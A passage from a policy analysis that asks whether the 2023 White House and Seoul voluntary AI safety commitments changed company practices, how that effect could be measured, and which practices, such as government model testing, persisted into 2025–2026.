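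Other events around the same time make the effect of the commitments hard to isolate. The public had just discovered chatbots, the European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act in June 2023, and CSET's *Summer of AI Action* lists other steps the US government took in the same period. Britain's request for information is especially hard to separate from the White House pledges. In September, a British minister asked Google DeepMind (2023) to describe its approach to seven areas of AI safety, and the company published its answers before Britain's AI safety summit. Microsoft wrote its autumn update for the same summit, but described each step as advancing a White House commitment. Both companies may have written down their practices because the British government asked, and it may have asked partly because the White House had shown that companies would agree to such requests.

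Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how well either voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI have worked. No published study seems to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or measured the same companies before and after they signed.

### How someone could measure the effect

The easiest improvement would be to reconstruct the missing baseline. Wang and colleagues published the sources behind all 480 scores. Another team could date those sources, search web archives for pages the companies have since deleted, and count the points each company had already earned by 20 July 2023. This would at least separate old disclosures from newer ones. Scoring the companies again every year with the same questions would then show which practices lasted.

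Comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed would help separate the effect of the commitments from other influences. Suppose the signatories scored 40% in mid-2023 and 65% two years later, while the other companies went from 30% to 50%. The signatories gained 25 points and the others gained 20, so the estimated effect is five points. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the commitments. The estimate would also be too low if the other companies had copied the signatories, as they would if the commitments had become a successful industry standard.

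Few companies make good comparisons. Seven of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had not signed the White House text: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Six of them are based outside the United States and answer to other governments. The seventh, xAI, announced itself in the same month as the first White House signing, so it has almost no earlier record. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, is also a poor comparison because it was launching its first big generative AI product at the time, and almost anything it did about such models would look new.

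Researchers could address this problem by comparing topics within each company. The commitments include reporting on safety tests but not on training data. If companies began to disclose more about tests after July 2023 but no more about data, that would suggest the commitments had an effect. It would still be far from proof, since companies have strong commercial and legal reasons not to disclose information about data.

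It is easier to judge whether a pledge changed what companies did when it asks for a specific document by a specific date, as the Seoul commitments did. The companies had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Three had one before they signed, and Stelling and colleagues found twelve by late 2025, so about nine appeared after the pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories that had published nothing. Some of the nine might have written a framework anyway because European rules were approaching. Even so, this is better evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what companies did than any available for the White House commitments, though it shows only that they wrote the documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria and found the promises in them too vague to predict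 what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word.

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. For example, a July 2023 email in which a manager asks for more red-teamers because of the White House pledge would be stronger evidence than progress reports. Budgets and launch checklists could show whether tests became longer or more thorough after the signing. The update that Microsoft and its partners promised the White House for the end of 2023 would also be useful, if they sent it.

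Outsiders rarely see such material, but they may gain more access to it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. A reviewer with access to the files could also ask when each practice began and who requested it. The auditors under the September 2026 accord could track this from the start by recording what each company was doing on the day it signed.

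### What lasted after the pressure eased

Political pressure on the companies fell in January 2025, when Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order. Practices that depended on that pressure should have weakened soon afterwards. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, which is consistent with public reporting having been partly a response to political pressure. But the largest developers kept testing their main models and publishing long reports on them, and OpenAI's bounties have grown.

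When a company keeps up a practice after a change of president, the evidence is ambiguous, because it would also keep up anything it had always meant to do. Red-teaming, for example, protects a company from embarrassment and lawsuits whoever is president. When a company drops a practice, that is more informative, but it can have other causes. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, but competition seems at least as likely an explanation as the change of president.

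Government testing has lasted best among the practices that began after 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the Biden administration, and the testing continued under Trump at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the two companies as the first to let the center examine their models. The Seattle Medium reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

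That month the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Google and Microsoft had promised in 2023 to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, but xAI is not known to have made that promise to the White House. Yet all three agreed to the tests at the same time, nearly three years after the first companies signed the White House commitments. The Seattle Medium attributes the government's new urgency to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had sharply increased worries about AI and cybersecurity the month before.
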